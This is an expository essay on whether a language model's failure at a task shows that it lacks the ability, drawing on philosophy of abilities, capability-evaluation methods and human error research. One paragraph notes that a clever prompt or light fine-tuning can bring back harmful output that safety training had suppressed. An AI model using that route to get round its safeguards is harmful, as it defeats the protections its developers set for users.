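# Does failure on a task show that a language model lacks the ability?

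## The inference from a mistake to a missing ability

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. It can answer questions, translate and write code, with uneven success. When a model gets a task wrong, the researchers and ordinary users testing it often conclude that it cannot do that kind of task. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when that conclusion follows.

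Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In an appendix, they used a public website to prompt GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, with "Three plus five equals" and printed the first five continuations. Four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number and went on with a story. From these five samples, Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond the current capability of GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict text. In the same year, OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, got such sums right. On harder sums, its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1.

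### What a model does with a question

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, usually words or pieces of words. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the example of "strawberry", which a tokenizer may cut into "str", "aw" and "berry". Language models have had trouble counting the r's in that word, and Grzankowski and colleagues liken this failure to a limit of perception, since a model has no direct access to the letters. Numbers raise a similar difficulty. In *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) found that a model failed to learn to add five-digit numbers when it received them in multi-digit pieces such as "32", and struggled when it received them digit by digit.

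The text that a user supplies is the prompt. From the prompt the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The pick is usually a weighted random draw, which is why one prompt gave Bender and Koller five different continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, then at temperature T the probability of that token is

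p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the top one. Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, report 157 tests from August 2020. They ran all but nine at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.7.

Suppose a model completing the sum gave "eight" a probability of 0.3 and every other continuation less. Five random draws would all miss "eight" about 17% of the time (0.7^5), but at temperature 0 the model would answer "eight" every time. These numbers are invented, and GPT-2 may not have favored "eight" at all. Bender and Koller didn't print probabilities, and the five continuations they printed are too few to tell whether it did.

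A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer, often because the prompt asks it to "think step by step". Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare it loosely to letting a student use pen and paper. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bender and Koller tried a sum because of the benchmark DROP, which tests reading comprehension with questions that call for simple arithmetic. The background conditions of a test are everything in it apart from the model and the question: the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of tokens the model may write, and any tools, such as a calculator.

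### The argument from failure

Written out, the inference from a mistake to a missing ability has two premises.

1. If the model had the ability, it would have succeeded at the task.
2. It did not succeed at the task.
3. Therefore the model lacks the ability.

The argument has a valid form, modus tollens, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Because the failure is usually documented, nearly every dispute about such an argument concerns the conditional in the first line. That conditional is false whenever something could mask the ability, meaning that the model would still have it but not show it.

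The 2020 conclusion about GPT-2 depends on the assumption that if it had been able to add three and five, it would have written "eight" after those four words, in random draws on a public website. That is far from obvious. The four words could just as well open a line of dialogue, as they do in several of the continuations, and characters in fiction get sums wrong. Bender and Koller had themselves seen how much the wording mattered. In another appendix, they gave GPT-2 a plea for help from a man being chased by a bear, and they remark that the choice of characters in the prompt made a big difference to the quality of the advice. GPT-2 probably could not add, at least not reliably, but inferring this from the five continuations requires an assumption that they do not support.

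Grzankowski and colleagues describe a milder version, which they call the Robustness Strategy. Its first premise is that a model with a given capability should perform robustly across every type of task for which the capability suffices. Its second is that the model fails at some task of that type. The conclusion is only that we should be less confident that the model has the capability. This is an inference to the best explanation, so a missing ability must explain the failure better than the alternatives do, and in their view an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule an ability out. For most purposes this is the better form of the argument, because it treats a failure as evidence but not as proof. How far confidence should drop depends on how much more likely the failure was without the ability than with it. For a bare prompt and a handful of random draws, the two likelihoods may be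 fairly close.

People still argue from failure, sometimes with better evidence. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a chess endgame task that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs, failed several times. It had feedback on its attempts and had already loaded chess software that could have checked whether its proposed positions were valid, but it did not change its approach. The paper infers that metacognition, the monitoring and correction of one's own performance, "appears to be missing". The assumption that a model with the ability would have succeeded is much more plausible here than it was for the sum, because Claude Code failed repeatedly despite having the means to recover. But the paper still infers the absence of a general ability from one task in one set-up.

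### Four strengths of negative claim

"It can't add" is a loose phrase, and a speaker may mean any of four things by it.

1. The model got this sum wrong on this occasion.
2. The model gets sums of this kind wrong at a stated rate, under stated background conditions.
3. The model cannot do such sums under any conditions.
4. No system of its kind can do them.

A single transcript proves that the model failed once. Estimating a failure rate requires many attempts at a fair selection of sums, along with a record of the prompt and the settings. The claim that the model cannot do such sums under any conditions covers every prompt, temperature and token budget, including untried ones, so test results alone can make it probable but cannot prove it. A claim about all systems of a kind also covers models that nobody has built yet, so it needs a reason that applies to the whole kind, such as a proof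 about the architecture or a theory of what the training can teach. A claim that a model, or a whole kind of model, cannot do something is categorical if it has no conditions or degrees attached. One genuine success refutes a categorical claim, but a report that a model failed last Tuesday, or fails 40% of the time with a given prompt, is consistent with any number of successes.

Bender and Koller go from the weakest claim to the strongest within a sentence. They observed GPT-2 fail five times on one sum with one prompt. They wrote that these responses "show" the problem to be beyond GPT-2's capability, with no mention of conditions except the word "current", and then extended that conclusion to every pure language model. They did not estimate a failure rate or try another prompt for the sum.

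The last step had support beyond the five continuations. The body of the paper defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and argues that a learner who meets only the forms has too little information to recover that relation. Its best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns from statistical patterns how one islander tends to reply to the other. The octopus then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer, because it has never connected the words with any objects.

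If this argument is sound, it shows without any testing that no pure language model understands language. But it does not show that a model can't complete the sum. The test is whether the next word is "eight", and which word comes next is a matter of form, which Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn from text. There are only a hundred sums of two single digits, few enough to memorise, and an octopus could learn the right endings without knowing what eight coconuts are. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" can itself count as an arithmetic task, so that training in prediction includes some training in arithmetic.

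Bender and Koller anticipated a similar problem in machine translation. They wrote that if models trained only on text ever translated as accurately as models trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and one might then have to say that accurate translation does not require understanding. They could say the same of arithmetic. That reply would preserve their thesis about meaning despite GPT-3's correct sums, but not the claim in their appendix, which was about whether a pure language model could solve the problem. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, a restriction that later quotations tend to omit. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, extend "LLM" (large language model) to systems that also process images and commands to tools. Strictly, a success by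 one of those systems would not count against the 2020 claim, but GPT-3's success does, because GPT-3 was trained only to predict strings.

The thesis about meaning is still disputed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls it an error to treat next-token prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning, but it also denies that current models have human-like, experiential understanding.

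Researchers also disagree more generally about how much failures can teach us. The computational linguists Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman held that a success is more useful to science than a failure, because a success proves that at least one neural network can do the task, while a failure may be due either to a weakness of all such networks or to the imperfect state of the technology. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply by Kodner, Payne and Heinz to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, argues the opposite. It holds that a success proves nothing unless the test can distinguish real success from apparent success, whereas a negative result is "proof positive" that a particular model in a particular learning setting is the wrong model of human cognition. The warning about successes is sound, but the claim about failures covers only one model in one setting,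 and the paper concedes that negative results do not conveniently eliminate whole classes of models. So even this firm defence of learning from failure does not extend to a conclusion about "any pure LM".

### Competence and performance

The idea that someone can fail at a task despite having the ability to do it is older than language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, because real speakers are also affected by what he called "grammatically irrelevant conditions", such as limited memory, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and random or characteristic errors in applying what they know. Ordinary speech contains many false starts and grammatical errors, but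 listeners do not usually conclude from these that the speaker does not know the language.

One of Chomsky's examples is a sentence with the subject "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most people can't follow it on a first hearing, even though it only applies the ordinary rule for relative clauses twice, putting one clause inside the other. The students recognized the boy, and the boy pointed out the man. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to memory, since the listener has to remember the unfinished first clause until the second one ends.

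Chomsky defines competence in terms of knowledge, but whether language models know anything is disputed. Millière and Rathkopf therefore restate the distinction between competence and performance without using that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair when the system does not succeed by luck and no auxiliary factor interferes. An auxiliary factor is a cause of failure unrelated to the ability being tested. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. A student who cheats can do well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic in the exam and do badly.

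Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply this lesson only to language models' successes, doubting that good performance shows competence while still accepting bad performance as a sign that competence is missing. This is too sweeping as a description of the whole field, since Warstadt and Bowman gave more weight to successes, but it seems about right for how people read a single embarrassing transcript.

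The distinction can be abused. Nobody can observe competence directly, as Chomsky admits of a speaker's knowledge of a language, so someone could blame any failure on performance. His own example is defensible because he names the interfering factor, and anyone can check his explanation by removing that factor. A listener puzzled by the sentence can work out who pointed out whom when given it on paper, with time to bracket the clauses.

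## What it means to have an ability

Explaining a model's failure as a performance error assumes that the model had the ability all along. Whether it did depends on what it means to have an ability. Philosophers studied that question long before language models existed, mostly because of free will. Many of them think that a free person could have acted differently, so they need to explain what "could" means.

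G. E. Moore gave an influential answer in *Ethics* (1912). As Vetter and Jaster state it in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017), a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. They call this conditional "almost uncontroversially false", though it does explain why a swimmer who is asleep in bed can still swim, and why her neighbour, who would sink, can't. It would also justify the argument from failure, whose first premise is that a model with the ability would have succeeded. If Moore's conditional were right, a single genuine attempt that failed would prove that the ability was missing. But the counterexamples to it have close counterparts among language models.

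### Missed putts, masks and comas

J. L. Austin's lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956) made famous the sort of case in which a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have holed the ball if she had tried. Yet nobody would conclude that she can't hole easy putts, since she holes nearly all of them. A defender of Moore can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains, that she kept her general ability to sink such putts and lacked only the specific ability to sink this one. Vetter and Jaster object that this reply implies that whenever a coin slips through your fingers, you were unable at that moment to pick it up.

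When someone fails at something they are able to do, something identifiable has often interfered. A cramp can stop a swimmer, hoarseness can stop a singer, and a gymnast may fail to do a handstand when drunk or on a rocking boat. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) calls an ability masked if the person has it but something would interfere with its use, and calls the interfering factor the mask. The swimmer with a cramp would fail if she tried to swim, but she still knows how.

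Jaster, following the philosopher Michael Fara, argues that adding "and nothing interfered" to the claim that a person can do something if she would succeed on trying makes the claim empty. Endless things might interfere with swimming, and all they have in common is that they interfere. The revised claim therefore means only that people can do whatever they would do if nothing stopped them, which is true of everyone and every action. Anyone who defends a language model against its failures faces the same danger. If ignorance of mathematics counts as interference, for example, then GPT-2 would have proved the Riemann hypothesis if nothing had interfered.

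In Peter van Inwagen's coma case, the conditional is true but the ability is missing, at least in one ordinary sense of "ability". Betty is in a coma and can't raise her arm, but she would succeed if she tried, because she could only try if she were awake. Vetter and Jaster give a sharper version, in which the coma leaves intact every mechanism Betty would use to add 279 and 315 in her head, and only prevents any thought from setting those mechanisms going. There is still a good sense in which she can't add the two numbers.

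### Success across many situations

Jaster's own proposal replaces the single conditional with a proportion. On her view, someone has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. If I is the number of relevant situations in which she intends to act, and P the number of those in which she succeeds, her modal success rate is

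v = P / I,

and she has the ability if v is high enough. A darts player who would hit the bull's eye in seven of every ten such situations has a rate of 0.7. The rate covers possible situations as well as actual ones, so it can differ from her track record, which is only evidence of it. Someone who has thrown three darts in her life may have been lucky with all three.

A golfer who misses a putt still has the ability to putt, because the miss only slightly lowers the proportion of situations in which she succeeds out of those in which she intends to. Betty, who is in a coma, has no ability to raise her arm. As long as we hold her coma fixed, there are no situations in which she intends to raise it, so the proportion has a denominator of zero and is undefined. Having an ability therefore requires at least one relevant situation in which the person forms the intention, which Jaster calls the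 existential requirement.

How high is high enough depends on what the speaker needs. Jaster's example is a poor driver who has driven once or twice. She can truthfully say "I can drive" when someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, and "I can't drive" when the car has to cross a crowded city. The relevant situations also vary, and Jaster uses this to separate general from specific abilities. Suppose Fred has trained to do handstands but has a broken arm. He has the general ability, because when we ask what his strength and balance allow, we count situations in which his arm is sound. He lacks the specific ability, because when we ask what he can do now, we count only situations in which his arm is broken.

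The argument from failure therefore has two readings. The first holds every detail of the situation fixed, including whatever made the attempt go wrong. Someone who tried and failed in that exact situation lacked the ability in this narrowest sense, so the first premise is true, but the conclusion does little more than repeat that she failed. The second reading lets the details vary. The conclusion is then more informative, because we can use it to predict later attempts, but one failure no longer establishes it, since someone with a success rate of 0.9 still fails about one time in ten.

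Jaster mentions Ann Whittle's suggestion that some specific abilities require a person to repeat her success under exactly the same circumstances, though Jaster isn't sure what this would take. A person's second attempt comes after her first, and she may be tired or have learned something. But a language model can start afresh from the same prompt a thousand times, so anyone with access to it can estimate its success rate in a single, exactly specified situation. That estimate is little evidence of its success rate with other prompts.

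### A definition for models

Jaster's account of abilities to act refers to intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to keep the useful part of the conditional analysis without settling that dispute. They begin with a naive procedure in which a tester asks the model one question under one set of background conditions, then concludes that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks the ability if it fails. They then give three requirements that a better account should meet.

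The first requirement for having an ability is reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability, from its vocabulary. It therefore has some chance of giving any answer that a good language model gives. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it will complete a sum correctly about once in 50,000 tries if the answer is a single token. It would be silly to say that UNIFORM can add, so an ability has to involve success across a range of questions.

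An account must also distinguish competence from performance. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room. Together, these two requirements give what they take to be the working assumption of most machine learning researchers, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions.

They reject this because of a third requirement, non-coincidence. Suppose someone tells a model "Whatever I ask, output 57", then asks for 23 + 34 and gets 57. The answer is right, but the model was following the instruction, and 57 only happened to be the sum. The same goes if the model is told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to pick 57. Kevin's record could mislead in a similar way if he had memorised the label of every vase in the test, or if he was sorting worn vases from well-kept ones and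 the forgeries happened to be worn.

To deal with coincidence, Harding and Sharadin put a conditional back in. They say a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task. A query is an instance of the task, such as the pair (23, 34), and the prompt turns it into text for the model. Harding and Sharadin call the if-clause "trying", but say their account doesn't depend on whether it really is trying.

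They also offer a behavioural test for the if-clause. An output counts as directed at the task if it meets two conditions. The model must be sensitive to changes that matter to the task, so that its output changes when they are made. And it must be insensitive to changes that don't matter, so that its output stays the same. For addition, changing one of the numbers matters and rewording the question does not. Applied to 23 + 34, the test should come out like this:

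| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Reword the question | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 becomes 58 | Stays 57 | Yes |
| The same, after an instruction always to output 57 | Stays 57 | Stays 57 | No |
| The same, after an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably changes | Probably changes | No |

Both conditions are needed. The model instructed to output 57 gives the same answer however the question is worded, so only changing the number exposes it. The model that answers at random does give different answers when the number changes, so it takes a rewording to expose it. Even then, it could repeat 57 by chance. If it draws evenly from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it has a 9% chance of giving 57 again after one rewording, but less than a 0.1% chance of giving it after each of three.

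A model can pass the test with wrong answers. If its answers are always one too low, so that it gives 56 for 23 + 34 however the question is worded, and 57 for 24 + 34, it counts as trying to add and failing.

Harding and Sharadin turn all this into a protocol with five steps.

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each.
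3. Turn every query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Test whether each output was directed at the task, using a test fixed in advance, and throw away those that were not.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it lacks the ability.

Bender and Koller's test of GPT-2 looks weak by this standard because it had no way to distinguish attempts from other output. A tester following the protocol would probably have discarded all five continuations and looked for a prompt that got GPT-2 to attempt the sum, since one continuation was not an answer and the others varied from sample to sample.

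### Why "it can't" is hard to establish

The words "some set of background conditions" make an ability claim existential, so a tester can show that a model can add by finding just one set of conditions in which it adds reliably. One correct answer could be luck, but reliable success on a few hundred varied sums under one good prompt would usually be enough.

Saying that a model lacks an ability means claiming that it would fail under every set of conditions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, and although most of them are gibberish, there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to test.

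Harding and Sharadin's own protocol has a gap. The second step requires several sets of conditions, but the last step is to conclude that the model lacks the ability if there is no set in which it succeeds. A model that fails in several sets might still succeed in one that wasn't tested. Strictly, then, the protocol can establish that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one.

There can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability. If skilled people have searched hard for a prompt that works and failed, and similar searches have usually succeeded when the ability was there, that is a good reason to think the ability is missing. Harding and Sharadin suggest fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, as another source of evidence. On their account, this strictly produces a new model. But if very little training brings out reliable success, the original model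 probably had the ability already, and the amount of training needed may be a rough measure of how hard the ability was to elicit.

Narrowing a claim that a model lacks an ability can also make it checkable. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are specific to a deployment, the setting in which people use a model. To test for these, the tester fixes whatever users can't change and varies only what they can. Harding and Sharadin mention customer service programs in which users choose from a fixed menu of questions. If the menu has twenty questions, a tester can try each one many times and report with confidence which ones the program can't answer.

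### How reliable is reliable?

Harding and Sharadin don't set a threshold for reliability, and they say it should depend on the ability. For something harmful, such as producing hate speech, it may matter if a model does it even once. For addition, a model that gets half its sums right is much like the driver who can manage an empty car park. Two people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether the model "can add", because they need different levels of reliability for different uses, such as homework help and accounting.

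Some human abilities seem to require only a very low success rate. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in world-record time although he almost always fails to do so when he tries. They also cite Anthony Kenny's example of pushing one's wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow on a tightrope, where a single performance may suffice. These cases are convincing because luck is such a poor explanation of them. But a single success shows very little when the task only requires a short answer that a random process could easily produce. So a low success rate can be compatible with an ability, but it has to be well above what guessing would achieve.

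The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alfred Mele's related distinction between simple and intentional abilities. Someone who rolled a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll a six, since she did it, but she lacked the intentional ability because she had no control over the result. When people ask what a language model can do, they nearly always mean something closer to the intentional sense.

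### Where does the model end?

"The model" could mean the mathematical function that scores possible next tokens, or that function plus the tokenizer and the procedure for picking tokens. A commercial chatbot may also have hidden instructions, filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and access to other programs.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the scoring function alone and treat everything else, including the tokenizer, as background conditions. They regard this as largely a matter of convention. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model, while whatever testers vary should not. When the surrounding software becomes elaborate enough, such as by chaining many model calls together, they think it is better to speak of a new model.

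Whether a failure shows a missing ability or a masked one can depend on what we count as part of the model. Suppose a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word in three pieces. If we treat the tokenizer as a background condition, it may be masking an ability to count letters, and a tester can check by typing the word with spaces between the letters. If we treat the tokenizer as part of the model, the trouble with ordinary spelling is a limitation of the model itself. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so a reader who knows that the model counts letters correctly only when they are spaced out doesn't need to choose between them.

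Suppose a perfect filter blocks every harmful text of a certain kind that a model produces. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability to produce such texts, but that the filter masks it, and the system made up of model and filter can't produce them at all. This seems right, and it means that a chatbot may lack an ability that the model inside it has. People who test a product on its public website can tell what the product does, but often can't tell what the underlying model can do.

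If the convention treats a calculator as a background condition, then nearly any model that can press the right keys can reliably multiply ten-digit numbers under some conditions. It can multiply in the sense that an accountant with a calculator can. But someone who asks whether the model can multiply may want to know whether it can do so without a calculator. We can't use the definition to answer the question until we specify which background conditions are allowed, so anyone who claims that a model can do something should say whether that includes using tools.

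### When the prompt does the work

If a model needs only one favourable set of conditions to count as having an ability, a tester could cheat with a prompt that supplies the answer. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this danger, but reply that a model which merely repeats information from its prompt isn't trying to do the task, so the behavioural test should exclude such cases.

Whether the test can distinguish adding from copying depends on how the tester applies it. Suppose a prompt asks for 23 + 34 and includes a hint with the correct answer, 57, which the tester's software has calculated. If the tester changes 23 to 24, the software changes the hint to 58, so a model that copies the hint changes its output correctly. If the tester rewords the question, the hint and the output both stay the same. The model therefore passes both parts of the test without adding the numbers. The tester can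 detect this by planting a wrong hint. If the prompt asks for 23 + 34 with the hint 61 and the model answers 61, it was copying. Harding and Sharadin say that ruling out a rival explanation requires changes for which the two explanations make different predictions, but the tester has to think of the rival explanation first.

A prompt that stays the same for every query can leak answers in this way only if it is very long. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model given a prompt listing all their sums could look up the answer instead of adding. A short, fixed instruction such as "think step by step" is less suspicious, because it contains no information about 23 or 34. Harding and Sharadin think that step-by-step prompting raises the chance that the model succeeds when it tries, whereas a few worked examples help partly by getting it to try the right task.

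A harder, intermediate case is a model that adds correctly only when the prompt explains how to carry a 1. The prompt supplies part of the method, but the model still has to apply it to each new pair of numbers. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) gives a similar example about people. Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to one particular song, using each beat to place the cards in an imagined building. Margot can do it with any music, but neither can do it in silence. Kittle holds that both have the ability to memorise a pack, even when no music is playing, but that Margot's ability covers a wider range of circumstances.

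Marvin can memorise cards, but only under one narrow condition. Someone who tested him in silence would see him fail every time and might conclude that he can't do it at all. Similarly, a model that needs a particular prompt to do a task can do it, but only under a narrow condition. That condition matters a great deal to a user who doesn't know the prompt, and any description of what the model can do should include it. But it limits the range of the ability and doesn't show that the ability is absent.

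### Telling attempts from non-attempts

The least secure part of Harding and Sharadin's account is the idea that a model's behaviour can show what its output was directed at. They admit that a behavioural test can't separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions, as real understanding and a perfect imitation of it might. They also note that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so testers can't check whether the model ignores irrelevant changes. A third limit they acknowledge is that it is unclear how much a tester must reword a question before the model can no longer be relying on a memorised version. They therefore expect that researchers will sometimes have to look at the computations inside the model.

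Unstable answers are also a problem for the behavioural test. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" but 56 to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Under the test, neither answer counts as an attempt to add, because rewording the question changed the output. But a person who is bad at sums also gives different answers on different occasions, and we would still say she was trying. If the tester throws away every unstable answer, a poor adder can look like a good one. Suppose a model gives stable answers to 400 of 1,000 sums, and 380 of those answers are right. Its success rate among "attempts" is 95%, although it may have got most of the 1,000 sums wrong. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They say any judgement of reliability has to take into account how many outputs the tester rejected, and they advise caution where a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. A tester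 should therefore report the number of rejected outputs along with the success rate.

In the extreme case, the tester rejects everything. UNIFORM's outputs are never directed at anything, so there is no query on which it tries to add and fails. If we read the definition as a plain if-then statement, UNIFORM satisfies it for addition and every other task. Harding and Sharadin obviously don't intend this, and Jaster's existential requirement, that the model tries in some relevant cases, would prevent it.

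Harding and Sharadin discuss a more realistic version of the problem. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, to stop models producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that in practice this makes a model less likely to try but leaves the ability intact, since a clever prompt or a little further training brings the behaviour back. If the training worked perfectly, however, no prompt could get the model to try, and we would want to say that the ability was gone. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, as in the case of Betty's coma. Harding and Sharadin suggest a remedy from the literature on human abilities, which is to require that a suitable action be practically available. They measure availability by how likely the model is to produce the action.

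A last difficulty concerns consistent mistakes. A model might add each column correctly but never carry, so that it gives 52 for 27 + 35 and 53 for 28 + 35, however the tester words the question. It passes the behavioural test, so it counts as trying to add and failing. But the definition depends on the *best* explanation of the output, and "it is adding without carrying" predicts the answers better than "it is adding". On that explanation, the model is succeeding at a different task, so its wrong answers no longer count against its ability to add. Any sufficiently regular error could be explained away like this, which can't be what Harding and Sharadin want.

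A teacher who saw these answers from a child would say that the child was trying to add, partly because the teacher had asked for addition and the child would accept the correction. A tester could likewise point out the missing carry to the model and see whether its next answers improve. Improvement would suggest that the model was trying to add, though it may also have learned the method from the correction. Either description is enough to predict the model's next answer. But whether its errors are evidence that it can't add depends on which description we choose, and we can't decide that from the answers alone.

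## The comparison with tired and drunk people

An accountant who adds up a bill wrongly after five glasses of wine still knows how to add. People who think critics give too much weight to a language model's mistakes often cite cases like this. Their argument has three premises.

1. People who are tired or drunk make mistakes at things they are able to do.
2. Such mistakes don't show that they lack the ability.
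3. A language model's mistakes are similar to these in the relevant respect.
4. Therefore a model's mistakes don't show that it lacks the ability.

The example of the drunk gymnast supports the first two premises. She still has the ability to do a handstand, although she would fall over if she tried one now. In a footnote, Vetter and Jaster qualify this example using a term from the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin. A narrow ability depends only on the person herself, not on her surroundings. The drunk gymnast lacks the narrow ability to do a handstand but keeps the general one, so the second premise is true only of general abilities. The narrow ability is the one that matters when deciding whether to let her try a handstand on a balcony now.

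How much the gymnast example shows about models depends on what the critic claims. If the claim is that anything with an ability succeeds whenever it tries, the gymnast is a counterexample whether or not models resemble her. But a careful critic claims only that a missing ability best explains particular failures by a particular model. Answering that claim requires the third premise, that models resemble her in the relevant respect, so we have to know what that respect is.

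When a drunk gymnast falls out of a handstand, we excuse her because of other things we know about her, since a drunk accountant who has never done a handstand may fall in exactly the same way. We also learn little from a drunken fall because even people who can do a handstand often fall when drunk. To use invented figures, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a stranger can do a handstand. Suppose also that people who can do one fall 80% of the time when drunk and 5% of the time when sober, and that people who can't do one always fall. Your estimate should drop only to 44% (0.8 / 1.8) if you see the stranger fall while drunk, but to about 5% (0.05 / 1.05) if you see her fall while sober.

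The analogy therefore requires evidence that the model was in a state comparable to drunkenness when it failed. Even with that evidence, the analogy shows only that the failure doesn't establish a lack of ability. It gives no reason to think the model has the ability, just as seeing a stranger fall over drunk gives no reason to think she can do a handstand when sober.

### Mistakes by people who are sober and rested

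Sober people also get simple things wrong. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews research on human error from several fields. In simple but nontrivial tasks, such as calculating or writing a line of a computer program, people usually make between 1 and 5 errors per 100 actions. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people who built spreadsheets on their own made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells, but we wouldn't conclude from this that they couldn't write a formula.

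Small error rates add up when one step depends on another. If a final figure depends on n cells, and each is wrong with probability e independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

With e at 3.9%, the chance of at least one error is 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. Real spreadsheets show a similar pattern. Panko lists inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, which found errors in 94% of them. Commercial auditors did most of the inspections, and each took several days. A tester who marked each spreadsheet as right or wrong would have failed almost everyone, including many people who could do every step.

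Stress makes people err more often. Panko reproduces a table by Swain and Guttman (1983) that shows how much stress multiplies a person's normal error rate. For work that requires diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies the rate by 5 for experienced workers and by 10 for people with less than six months' experience. An experienced worker who normally errs 2% of the time would then err 10% of the time. Calm and practice never bring the rate to zero, and in the same table very low stress doubles it.

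People can have an ability and still make occasional errors, so a model that gets 3% of its sums wrong may still be able to do them. This reasoning doesn't obviously extend to a model that gets 60% wrong. A competent person fails that often only when seriously impaired, so anyone who argues that such a model has the ability needs the comparison with drunk people.

### Sleep loss and alcohol in the laboratory

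*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) expressed the effect of fatigue on performance as an equivalent amount of alcohol. It found that moderate fatigue impaired performance more than the amount of alcohol at which driving becomes illegal.

Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000) used a larger set of tests in *Development of measures of fatigue*, a report for the Australian government. They recruited 20 long-haul truck drivers and 19 people with other jobs, and gave everyone a three-hour practice session. In one condition they kept the volunteers awake for 28 hours and tested them every hour or two. In the other they gave the same people drinks intended to raise their blood alcohol from zero to 0.1% in steps of 0.025 percentage points, and tested them after each step. The eight tests included reaction time, tracking, watching a clock for rare events, visual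 search and logical reasoning.

On most of the tests, 17 to 19 hours without sleep impaired the volunteers as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. They reached that point between about 10.30 p.m. and just after midnight, when many people are still awake. The exact hours are probably less reliable than they look. In *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) warn that earlier studies of this type had problems with practice effects (people improve at a test by repeating it) and, more importantly, with the statistic they used to measure change.

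The effects also depended on the test. Going without sleep had no effect on logical reasoning or visual search, but alcohol markedly reduced accuracy on both. A volunteer who failed the logic test could therefore have reasonably blamed alcohol, but not lack of sleep. An excuse for a model's failure also has to fit the task. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into pieces, that may explain why the model miscounts the r's, but not why it gets the capital of Australia wrong.

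More recently, *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* (Lowrie and Brownlow, 2020) tested 30 young adults in a driving simulator, once rested, once after 24 hours awake and once with breath alcohol slightly above the Scottish driving limit. Their braking and lane-changing times averaged 2.23 seconds when rested, 2.34 when drunk and 2.86 when sleep-deprived. One sleep-deprived driver fell asleep and left the road.

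All 30 drivers were licensed, and Lowrie and Brownlow had also tested each of them when rested. So when a sleepless driver left the road, it was already clear that this person could drive.

### Why we excuse a drunk person's mistakes

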